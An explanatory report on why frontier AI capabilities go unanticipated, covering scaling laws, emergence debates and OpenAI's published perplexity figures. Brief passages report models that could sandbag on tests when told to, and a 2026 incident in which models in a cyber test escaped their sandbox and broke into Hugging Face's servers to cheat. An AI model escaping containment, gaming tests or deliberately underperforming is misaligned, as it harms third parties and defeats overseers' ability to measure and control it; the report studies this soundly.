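# Unanticipated capabilities in frontier AI models and society's readiness for them

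## What makes a capability unanticipated

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The best-known examples are large language models, programs that take in and produce text and increasingly handle images and sound and operate other software. Their abilities come from training on large amounts of data rather than from explicit programming, so developers have to test a model to find out whether it can, for example, write a working program, translate a contract, solve an olympiad problem, or find a flaw in a web server. Sometimes the results surprise the developer. In other cases, the developer misses an ability that users find later, or knows about one and doesn't disclose it. People call all three kinds of ability "unanticipated", though they require different evidence and have different remedies.

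### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly to bring the outputs closer to a target. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the target is the next token (roughly a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" is the field's term for the computing power used to train or run a model.

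During pretraining, engineers can track a model's progress by its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. They run the model on text it has not seen, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size, data and compute. Developers can use it to estimate a large model's loss from the losses of small ones before paying to train the large one.

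But the loss is an average over every kind of text, so nobody can tell from it whether the model can spot that flaw in the web server. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, similarly says that performance averaged over many tasks improves fairly predictably as models grow, but performance on a specific real-world problem is much harder to predict.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training makes it more usable through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or from a program that checks mathematics answers or runs code. In 2023 the UK government wrote that models learn most of their core capabilities in pretraining. Bengio and colleagues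 describe a shift during 2025, when improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, as models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. If that is right, developers' best forecasting formula applies to pretraining, which accounts for a shrinking share of the improvements in new models.

Developers test models throughout development, but early results can mislead because a model may do badly on a benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) before fine-tuning and well after it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how its member developers test for dangerous abilities. The cheapest method compares the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may not investigate its biology abilities further.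 A more demanding method tests whether the model can help a novice past a step that experts think holds novices back, such as laboratory technique. The most expensive method simulates a long stretch of an attack, gives the model to only some of the participants, and compares how many succeed with and without it.

Developers specify in advance which abilities would worry them, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, and then test for those. An ability that nobody thought to list can go unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that two models can perform alike on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, risky field. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, therefore has good reason to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in its sample safety framework.

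Outside organizations also test models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. The institute uses automatically graded questions, simulated computer networks, specialists who try to break a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. It acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

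A capability can go unanticipated because a model's score depends on more than its weights. It also depends on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools, training or computing budget that make a model show an ability it already has. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model whose harness lets it pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent. On a public benchmark of software-engineering tasks in late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents with the best available harnesses had an average success rate almost 40% above that of the strongest models in a minimal harness. A tester who used only the minimal harness would have greatly underestimated what the models could do.

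Meanwhile, the developer may have begun to use the model for its own work, which is called internal deployment. This can happen before release or instead of it. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know especially little about this part of the process, and that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public.

Developers release models in several ways. A company may offer a model through a website or through a programming interface that other firms' software can use. Either way, the weights stay on the company's machines, and it can monitor use, add safeguards or cut off access. In a staged release, selected users get the model first and access widens later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. After release, users do much of the measuring, mostly without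 meaning to. Bengio and colleagues count almost a billion users of general-purpose AI, who together try more things than any test team can.

### Unpredicted, undiscovered, undisclosed

The 2023 UK government paper describes, in one sentence, capabilities "unanticipated by model developers before training" and "often only discovered by users after deployment". It helps to separate these two kinds of surprise, and to add the case in which the developer was not surprised.

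An ability is *unpredicted* if nobody said before training that the model would have it. Before its release, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, surprised its developer with how skilled it was at attacking software. The evidence on whether an ability was predicted comes from dated forecasts and from scaling experiments, in which researchers extrapolate from small models and then compare the result with a large one. A prediction such as "The next model will be better at programming" is nearly always true and gives a bank or a software firm almost nothing to act on. "The next model will find exploitable flaws in widely used browsers" is more useful because it is specific enough that it could turn out wrong. The more specific a prediction has to be, the more abilities count as unpredicted, from very few under the loosest standard to nearly all under the strictest.

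Researchers also use a narrower term, *emergent*, for abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller models' scores. An ability can improve smoothly with model size and still be unpredicted if nobody was measuring it.

An ability is *undiscovered* if the model had it at release and nobody had found it. For example, people who tried GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, found that it could write simple computer programs from descriptions in plain English. Evidence of undiscovered abilities comes from comparing the developer's test results with what users or researchers later got the model to do, and from elicitation experiments, which show how much of an ability ordinary testing misses. Developers keep updating their products after release, often with further fine-tuning, so an ability that a user finds later may have come from an update.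 A later discovery shows that the tests missed an ability only if the model still has the same weights as when it was tested.

An ability is *undisclosed* if insiders knew of it and the public did not. This can happen with unreleased models, such as those OpenAI still held back in the autumn of 2026. The natural way to show it is to compare internal models with released ones and establish when the company learned of the ability and when it told anyone. The company usually holds that evidence, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish, what outside testers are allowed to say, and occasionally an incident that reveals an internal system. Some abilities are only partly disclosed. In July 2025 an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The public knew of the result within days, but nobody outside the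 company could use the model or find out what else it could do.

The same ability can belong to more than one of these categories. If a developer is surprised by a test result in March and doesn't disclose it until June, the ability was unpredicted by everyone and, for those three months, undisclosed to everyone outside the developer. Each category needs a different remedy. Better forecasting helps with unpredicted abilities, and better testing helps with undiscovered ones. Neither helps with undisclosed abilities, because developers also need a duty, or at least a reason, to tell someone what they have found.

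### Capability, tendency and effect

A capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, while a tendency (often called a "propensity" in the literature) is what it does unprompted in ordinary use. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, shows the difference. The UK AI Security Institute tested models released up to October 2025 and found that some could sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that any had done so spontaneously. Tendencies can also change while measured capabilities stay the same. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects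 this distinction. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, including any tendency to hallucinate (present false statements as fact).

A capability is distinct from its effect on the world. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain in which a capability is developed, spreads to users, is used harmfully, causes an initial harm and then has a wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails. The initial harm occurs only if an employee is deceived and the criminal gets into the company's systems. The wider impact occurs only if the criminal then does something further, such as selling weapons designs to a foreign state. People can intervene at each step, so even a frightening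 capability may have little or no effect.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts an incident from the summer of 2026, based on OpenAI's own report. Models in a cyber-capability test escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Their ability to break in was a capability, their doing so when their task was to pass a test showed a tendency, and the compromised servers were the effect. Someone who had predicted the capability could still have been badly wrong about the tendency and the effect.

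The distinction also explains how official assessments that seem to contradict each other can both be true. The UK government warned in 2023 that models may be more capable than evaluations indicate. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" that mostly runs the other way, with systems doing well in tests but falling short in practical work. The first warning concerns the most that a skilled and persistent user could get out of a model, and the second concerns what ordinary users typically get. A high score does not always establish that a model has a capability, because the test questions may have been in its training data or it may have found a shortcut through a multiple-choice format. A failure is also weak evidence that a capability is absent, since a better prompt or harness might have produced a success.

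### What it would mean to be prepared

The claim that society is unprepared is hard to check without specific criteria. Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, working out possible responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They call a society resilient if it can keep this cycle going. This suggests that those who must respond to a particular ability are prepared only if they know of it, have the means to respond, and have time to do so before the ability is widely available.

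The test applies to particular people and a particular ability, so hospitals may fail it for an ability even if software companies pass. Means can be anything that works at some point in the causal chain, such as penalties that deter misuse, filters that stop a deceptive email, or backup power for a hospital during an outage. Budgets, staff and working countermeasures are better evidence that these means exist than published strategies are.

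A useful term for the time condition is the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The term comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which starts the buffer slightly earlier, once there is a clear forecast that the ability is coming. Toner argues that the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls fast after someone first reaches it, so restrictions on access can delay an ability's spread but can't prevent it indefinitely.

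Let *F* be the date on which an ability first appears in a frontier model and *W* the date on which it is widely available, so that the buffer is *W* − *F*. Let *K* be the date on which the responders learn of it, and *R* the time that their response takes. They are in time if

*K* + *R* ≤ *W*.

A good forecast puts *K* before *F* and gives responders more time than the buffer alone. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI systems that find software flaws. If an ability stays undiscovered or undisclosed, *K* falls after *F*, and the buffer runs down while nobody is responding. A developer that keeps a model in-house delays *K* but probably also delays *W*, so whether responders gain time depends on which date moves further.

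The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones gives a rough estimate of the buffer. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put that gap at four to eight months in 2025. If it is eight months and responders hear of an ability after three, they have five months left to act. That is enough time for a firm that can ship a software fix in six weeks, but too short for a legislature to respond with a major law, which Bengio and colleagues note typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The estimate is rough because open models may take longer to catch up on some abilities than on others, and because a company that sells cheap public access to a closed model can bring *W* forward to the day of release, unless its safeguards hold.

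## Why a model's average error is predictable and its abilities are not

Before a large training run, developers can often forecast the model's average error, or loss, accurately, but nobody has a comparable formula for what the model will be able to do.

### Forecasting the loss

A common form of the scaling law is

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* · *C*^(−*b*).

Here *C* is the compute used in training, measured in arithmetic operations, and *L*(*C*) is the resulting model's loss. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. It is above zero because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, can't be predicted however much a model is trained. The second term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. The constant *a* is the size of that part at one unit of compute, and *b*, a positive number usually well below one, sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

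To find the three constants, a developer trains a series of small models, each with more compute than the last, and fits the formula to their losses. In an invented example, the smallest run uses one unit of compute and the best fit is *L*₀ = 0.6, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1. The losses are then 1.20 at one unit, 1.08 at ten and 0.98 at a hundred, and the formula predicts 0.84 at ten thousand. The developer can calculate that last figure before starting the run, which would use a hundred times as much compute as any earlier one. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor. If you plot *L* − *L*₀ against *C* with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line with slope −*b*, and you can extend the line to forecast the loss.

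Developers trust the line to continue because it has held before, though no theorem guarantees that it will. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes results that fit such a line with only tiny deviations, over dozens of data points and several powers of ten. The paper likens model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since a shortage of any one limits what the others can do. So the law holds for a particular recipe, with these three in the right proportions. A developer who changes the network's design or the training text may need new constants. The forecast also covers only the kind of text on which the developer measured the loss.

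### What the average leaves out

The loss counts every token equally. Most tokens in a large body of text are routine, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a common word, and only a few depend on valuable knowledge. Suppose that recognising a certain kind of security flaw helps to predict one token in 100,000, and that learning to do so raises the probability a model gives the correct token in those places from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.5, a very large improvement, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.000045. A developer who tracks the loss to two decimal places would not see the change, and one who tracks it to six could not tell whether it came from the new skill or from slightly better prediction of punctuation.

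Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to state this contrast in full, although they say that others had already made the individual points. They argue that performance on any one task can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly, because each task is a "tiny slice" of what a model can output. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

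Three examples show how abruptly a model's abilities can improve as it grows. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved three-digit additions less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version solved 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model solved 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in which guessing earns 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The previous hundredfold increase in size had improved that share very little.

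The examples are less dramatic than they look. Gopher's jump spans a more than fortyfold increase in size, so its performance could have climbed steadily between the two measurements, and researchers have since argued over how much of such jumps comes from the way tests score answers. Still, even with a perfect forecast of the loss, someone who had seen only the smaller models' addition results would have had little reason to expect 80%.

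Some abilities grow gradually but are still surprising. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as simple recommendation systems, with very little training data for the task. Larger models did steadily better, but it was surprising that general text models could do the job at all. Surprises also arise because users can type in anything. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for the game, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked, which a forecast based on the game's intended use would have missed.

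Ganguli and colleagues argue that a dependable fall in loss makes a large training run a safer investment, because lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks. A company can therefore justify the expense before anyone knows which abilities the model will have.

### Skills in order of usefulness

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed one explanation, the "quantization model", for why a model's average error falls smoothly even though its individual abilities arrive unevenly. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, and that it first learns the ones that most reduce its average error.

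Number the skills in that order, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of tokens that skill *i* helps to predict. Assume that later skills are rarer, with *p*ᵢ proportional to 1/*i*^(1+*s*) for some positive number *s*. Assume also that each skill saves the same amount of loss, *d*, on every token where it helps. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays for the ones it lacks, so its loss is

*L*₀ + *d* · (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …), which is approximately *L*₀ + *k*/*n*^*s*,

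where *k* is a constant. If the number of skills that a model can learn grows as a power of compute, this is the scaling law again. The smooth curve is the sum of a great many small steps.

The theory predicts that abilities arrive in order of how much they help to predict text, which may have little to do with how much they matter to a hospital or a bank. An important skill that rarely helps to predict ordinary writing should arrive late, after many successively larger models have shown no sign of it. The theory also predicts that a given fall in loss brings more skills as the loss approaches the floor. If *s* = 1 and *k* = 10, a model with 100 skills is 0.10 above the floor, one with 200 is 0.05 above it, and one with 400 is 0.025 above it. The second fall is half the size of the first but brings twice as many new skills.

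Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial collection of small puzzles whose frequencies followed the assumed pattern. As predicted, networks learned individual puzzles abruptly while the average loss fell along a power law. Their evidence from real language models was more tentative. The theory assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, but real abilities are probably messier. GPT-4, for instance, decodes a simple cipher much more reliably when the message is a likely sentence than when it is an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule is the same.

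Useful abilities probably also draw on many skills at once. To find a flaw in a web server, a model needs to know the programming language, how browsers and servers exchange data, and something about how attackers think. On this theory, the model would gain the ability only when it learned the rarest of those skills. But nobody has a list of the skills, let alone their order, so even if the theory is right, it explains past surprises much better than it predicts new ones.

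### OpenAI's published figures

For years the losses of the largest models were trade secrets. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted on 22 November 2026, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pachocki regards log-perplexity as the main measure of progress. In his simplified picture, pretraining creates abilities that are hard to predict, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out the ones the developer wants.

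He links abilities to particular values. In passages that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he also writes that OpenAI's models began to produce "groundbreaking results" on open mathematics problems after an upgrade to a base model at about 0.76, and that he expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki associates with it | Average probability per token |
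|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation | 0.37 |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning | 0.40 |
| below 0.80 | later models | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | above 0.45 |
| about 0.76 | a later model | solutions to open mathematics problems | 0.47 |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | future models | unknown | 0.50 to 0.51 |

The last column is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the log-perplexity, so GPT-3.5's value is *e*^(−0.99), or 0.37. The result is a geometric mean, which a few very bad predictions pull down sharply. For example, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice in training. With base-2 logarithms, the column would run from about 0.50 to 0.62.

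Small differences in the probability a model gives each token compound, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An improvement from 0.40 to 0.47 per token may seem small for the distance between GPT-4 and a model that settles open questions in mathematics. Over 100 tokens of typical test text, however, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual passage a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does. This makes it more plausible that a small change in loss could matter a great deal for a long proof or program, although writing a correct new proof is a different task from predicting existing text.

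Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, says in a remark that thezvi reproduces that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the graph.

### How much weight the figures can bear

OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. That is a narrow basis for measuring general intelligence. Pachocki defends the choice by saying that OpenAI relies on these numbers most, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It may also be a poor guide to some abilities of newer models. If later models trained on more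 code in a similar style, their loss on this snapshot could fall without any improvement in, say, medical diagnosis. A low score also doesn't rule out false outputs, since a model can become very good at predicting text that contains mistakes. Google DeepMind researchers similarly caution in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove accuracy.

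Loss per token is hard to compare between developers because each may use a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Suppose two models give a file of code the same overall probability, with a total loss of 200. If one developer's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 320, the losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63. The second model looks far better, although both predict the file equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this makes it difficult to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, because Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word.

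Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file, which is the same for every model, keeps the choice of tokenizer from distorting the comparison. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggests this measure in a statement quoted by thezvi. Microsoft could skip the correction for its own MAI-2 Base because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. It reports a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This allows a good test of Pachocki's view that a base model's loss largely determines what later training can bring out. If that view is right, MAI-2 should have roughly the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol once Microsoft has put as much effort into post-training as OpenAI did.

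OpenAI's own series may also have a tokenizer problem. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has roughly twice as many distinct tokens, so each token probably covers more text, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would look somewhat worse than they are.

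That possibility matters because the graph has an odd stretch in the middle. According to the newsletter thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together, although almost three years separate them. The loss then drops steeply, starting with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The newsletter, which reports his concern in a single sentence, doubts that he is right but allows that he could be, since OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test text is small. All the models are tested on the same text, but an unlucky choice of files could still affect some scores more than others. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text, measured per byte.

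The flat stretch also has an ordinary explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that, by an outside estimate, GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep drop mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation of its own research. If so, the series is not strictly a scaling law, which describes one training recipe at increasing scale. The points on this graph come from a succession of recipes, so nobody could have predicted the 2026 drop by extending a line through small models from 2023.

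If the flat stretch is real, it counts against the idea that loss measures a model's intelligence, because GPT-5.2 could do a great deal that GPT-4 could not. The main reason, which Pachocki concedes in his own list of the measure's limits (reproduced in Mint's *Explained*), is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark scores into a single index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

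Pachocki could reply that GPT-4's pretraining had already created the ability to reason and that later training merely brought it out, which is close to what he says about how reasoning models came about. This may well be true, but it makes his view harder to test, since any later improvement can be credited to a latent ability. The direct test would be to give GPT-4's base model the post-training that GPT-5.2 received. If the result fell far short of GPT-5.2, then two base models with nearly the same loss would differ greatly in what later training can draw out of them.

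Open-weight models allow a rougher test, because outsiders can measure their losses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov compares open reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's index still rise over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On these figures, roughly half of recent progress came from something other than lower loss. The result hardly changes when the test text is code, web pages or assorted pretraining data, which somewhat eases the concern about OpenAI's reliance on code. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. If it does, it would matter for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity.

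Loss accounts for the other half of progress, which is a respectable share for a single number. It also tracks average results on broad sets of multiple-choice tasks, even among models of different sizes. But the evidence does not establish that particular values of the loss bring particular abilities. Compute, data and post-training all improved over the same years, and thezvi asks how much of the correlation comes from everything getting better at once. The series has so few values, and Pachocki chose the abilities to match them after the fact, so almost any smooth measure of progress would seem to have thresholds.

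Even the size of the next improvement is uncertain, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove more than a third of the removable loss if the floor is 0.60, but about an eighth if it is 0.30. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's limits too. He expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, much as the theory of discrete skills would suggest.

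Pachocki's one real forecast is that new transformative abilities will appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. "I don't know what those capabilities will be", he writes, and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. This is about as vague as forecasting that the next model will be better at programming. He could make the forecast much more useful by naming, before a model reaches 0.70, a task that he expects it to perform and that no earlier model can.

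## Do abilities jump as models grow, and can they be forecast?

Pachocki's forecast concerns unnamed abilities, but since 2022 other researchers have studied how scores on a single task, such as adding three-digit numbers, change as models get larger. Scores rise steadily on some tasks, but on others they stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply. Researchers disagree over whether the models really change that suddenly or the scoring makes it look as if they do. The practical question is whether tests of only the small models could have predicted what the large one would do.

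### The claim that abilities emerge

The field still uses the definition of emergence from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), although the models in that paper are now several generations old. Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered published results for several families of models, including GPT-3 and Gopher, and plotted each model's score on a task against the compute used to train it. They counted an ability as emergent if the score stayed close to guessing up to some scale and was well above guessing beyond it.

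Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. The models received no special training for any task. For the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues plot, the prompt gave two worked examples and then a new question. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 tasks into those where scores jumped, those where they rose smoothly and those where no model beat guessing. They judged by eye because any numerical rule for "close to guessing" would have been just as subjective. About 40 tasks fitted none of these descriptions, some because they had too few questions to give a reliable score. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 emergent abilities in the lists that Wei and colleagues published.

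One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several powers of ten, then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, in line with the addition results described earlier. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters. Another example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. None of the GPT-3 models or smaller Gopher models did better than guessing, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored more than 20% above guessing.

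Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead even the models' developers. Given a single example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training method was the cause, and they suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM without any such change but with about eight times as much compute, and it scored clearly above guessing.

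The scale at which an ability appears depends on how the developer trains the model. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain this. Another team found that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. A different team soon got the benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. So a claim that a dangerous ability requires a model of a certain size may stop being true when someone finds a better way to design or train models.

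Wei and colleagues also found no clear pattern in which tasks jump. Arithmetic supplied some of the most famous examples, but a relatively low share of the mathematical tasks in BIG-Bench were emergent. The share was among the highest for tasks labelled analogical reasoning or emotional understanding, while tasks labelled logical reasoning did not stand out.

### How scoring can create a jump

BIG-Bench's creators had noticed that as the models in a family grew, accuracy on a task could jump while loss on the correct answers fell smoothly. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they checked six emergent tasks. Among the small models, whose scores were all near chance, the larger ones gave the correct answers a higher probability, an improvement that the scores didn't reflect.

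In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into a general explanation. Suppose that a correct answer is *L* tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent of one another. If the test gives a point only when the whole answer is right, the expected score is

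*p*^*L*.

The table shows what happens to answers of 20 and 200 tokens as *p* rises.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right | Chance that all 200 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% | practically zero |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | practically zero |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 98% | 82% |

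Counting wrong tokens would show a steady improvement from the first row to the last. Marking whole 20-token answers would show almost no ability at 0.80 and an impressive one at 0.99. With 200-token answers, the same models would seem to have no ability until nearly the last row.

Small tests exaggerate the apparent jump in ability. A model with a 0.70 chance of getting each token right gets a 20-token answer entirely right about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test with 100 such questions it will very probably score zero, and a researcher may conclude that the model can't do the task.

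Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option more probability than any other. If a wrong answer stays at 35%, raising the probability of the right answer from 10% to 34% doesn't change the model's score, but raising it to 36% earns the point.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 and its successors with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, scores on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted the token insertions, deletions and changes needed to correct each of the same answers, scores improved smoothly. By adding many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

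They next examined the claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one hand-labelled list appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's outputs were public, so they rescored some of its multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps disappeared under this score. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image-recognition networks, which nobody had thought had emergent abilities. A network that steadily improved at classifying handwritten characters seemed to gain the ability suddenly when it was given credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

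The re-marking experiments are the strongest part of this case, since they changed the marks without changing the models' answers. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because exact match and multiple choice are such common ways to mark a test that they would appear often in any list. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family (nearly 90,000, by their figures) that some would probably show a jump by chance.

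Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his coauthors were more cautious in the paper, concluding that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and warning readers not to infer that language models can't have emergent abilities. They also acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

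### Jumps that survive other scoring rules

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They marked three emergent writing tasks with every scoring rule that BIG-Bench provides, including several that give partial credit, and the jump remained under all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Schaeffer and colleagues show that two of the partial-credit rules, BLEU and ROUGE, also drop sharply when a model makes slightly more errors. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it contains no four-word sequence to match. Another observation from 2022 is stronger evidence. On three of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers began to fall faster at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply, so something other than the marking had changed there.

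Du and colleagues gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark, and plotted the results against each model's pretraining loss instead of its size. They scored the models by accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. Because the last two are not all-or-nothing measures like accuracy, the scoring rule alone can't have produced the bend.

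This doesn't contradict the LaMDA result, because a jump may be real on one task and an artefact on another. Even a bend in a smooth measure may not reflect a sudden gain in knowledge. A model probably can't show what it knows on a multiple-choice test until it has learned how such tests work, and it might learn that quite suddenly. If so, the bend appears when the test starts to measure the model's knowledge, which may have been growing for some time.

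Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This is close to Pachocki's view. Developers can predict the loss, but that isn't enough to forecast when an ability will first appear. Researchers find the loss threshold for a task by testing models on both sides of it, so somebody must already have built a model that can do the task.

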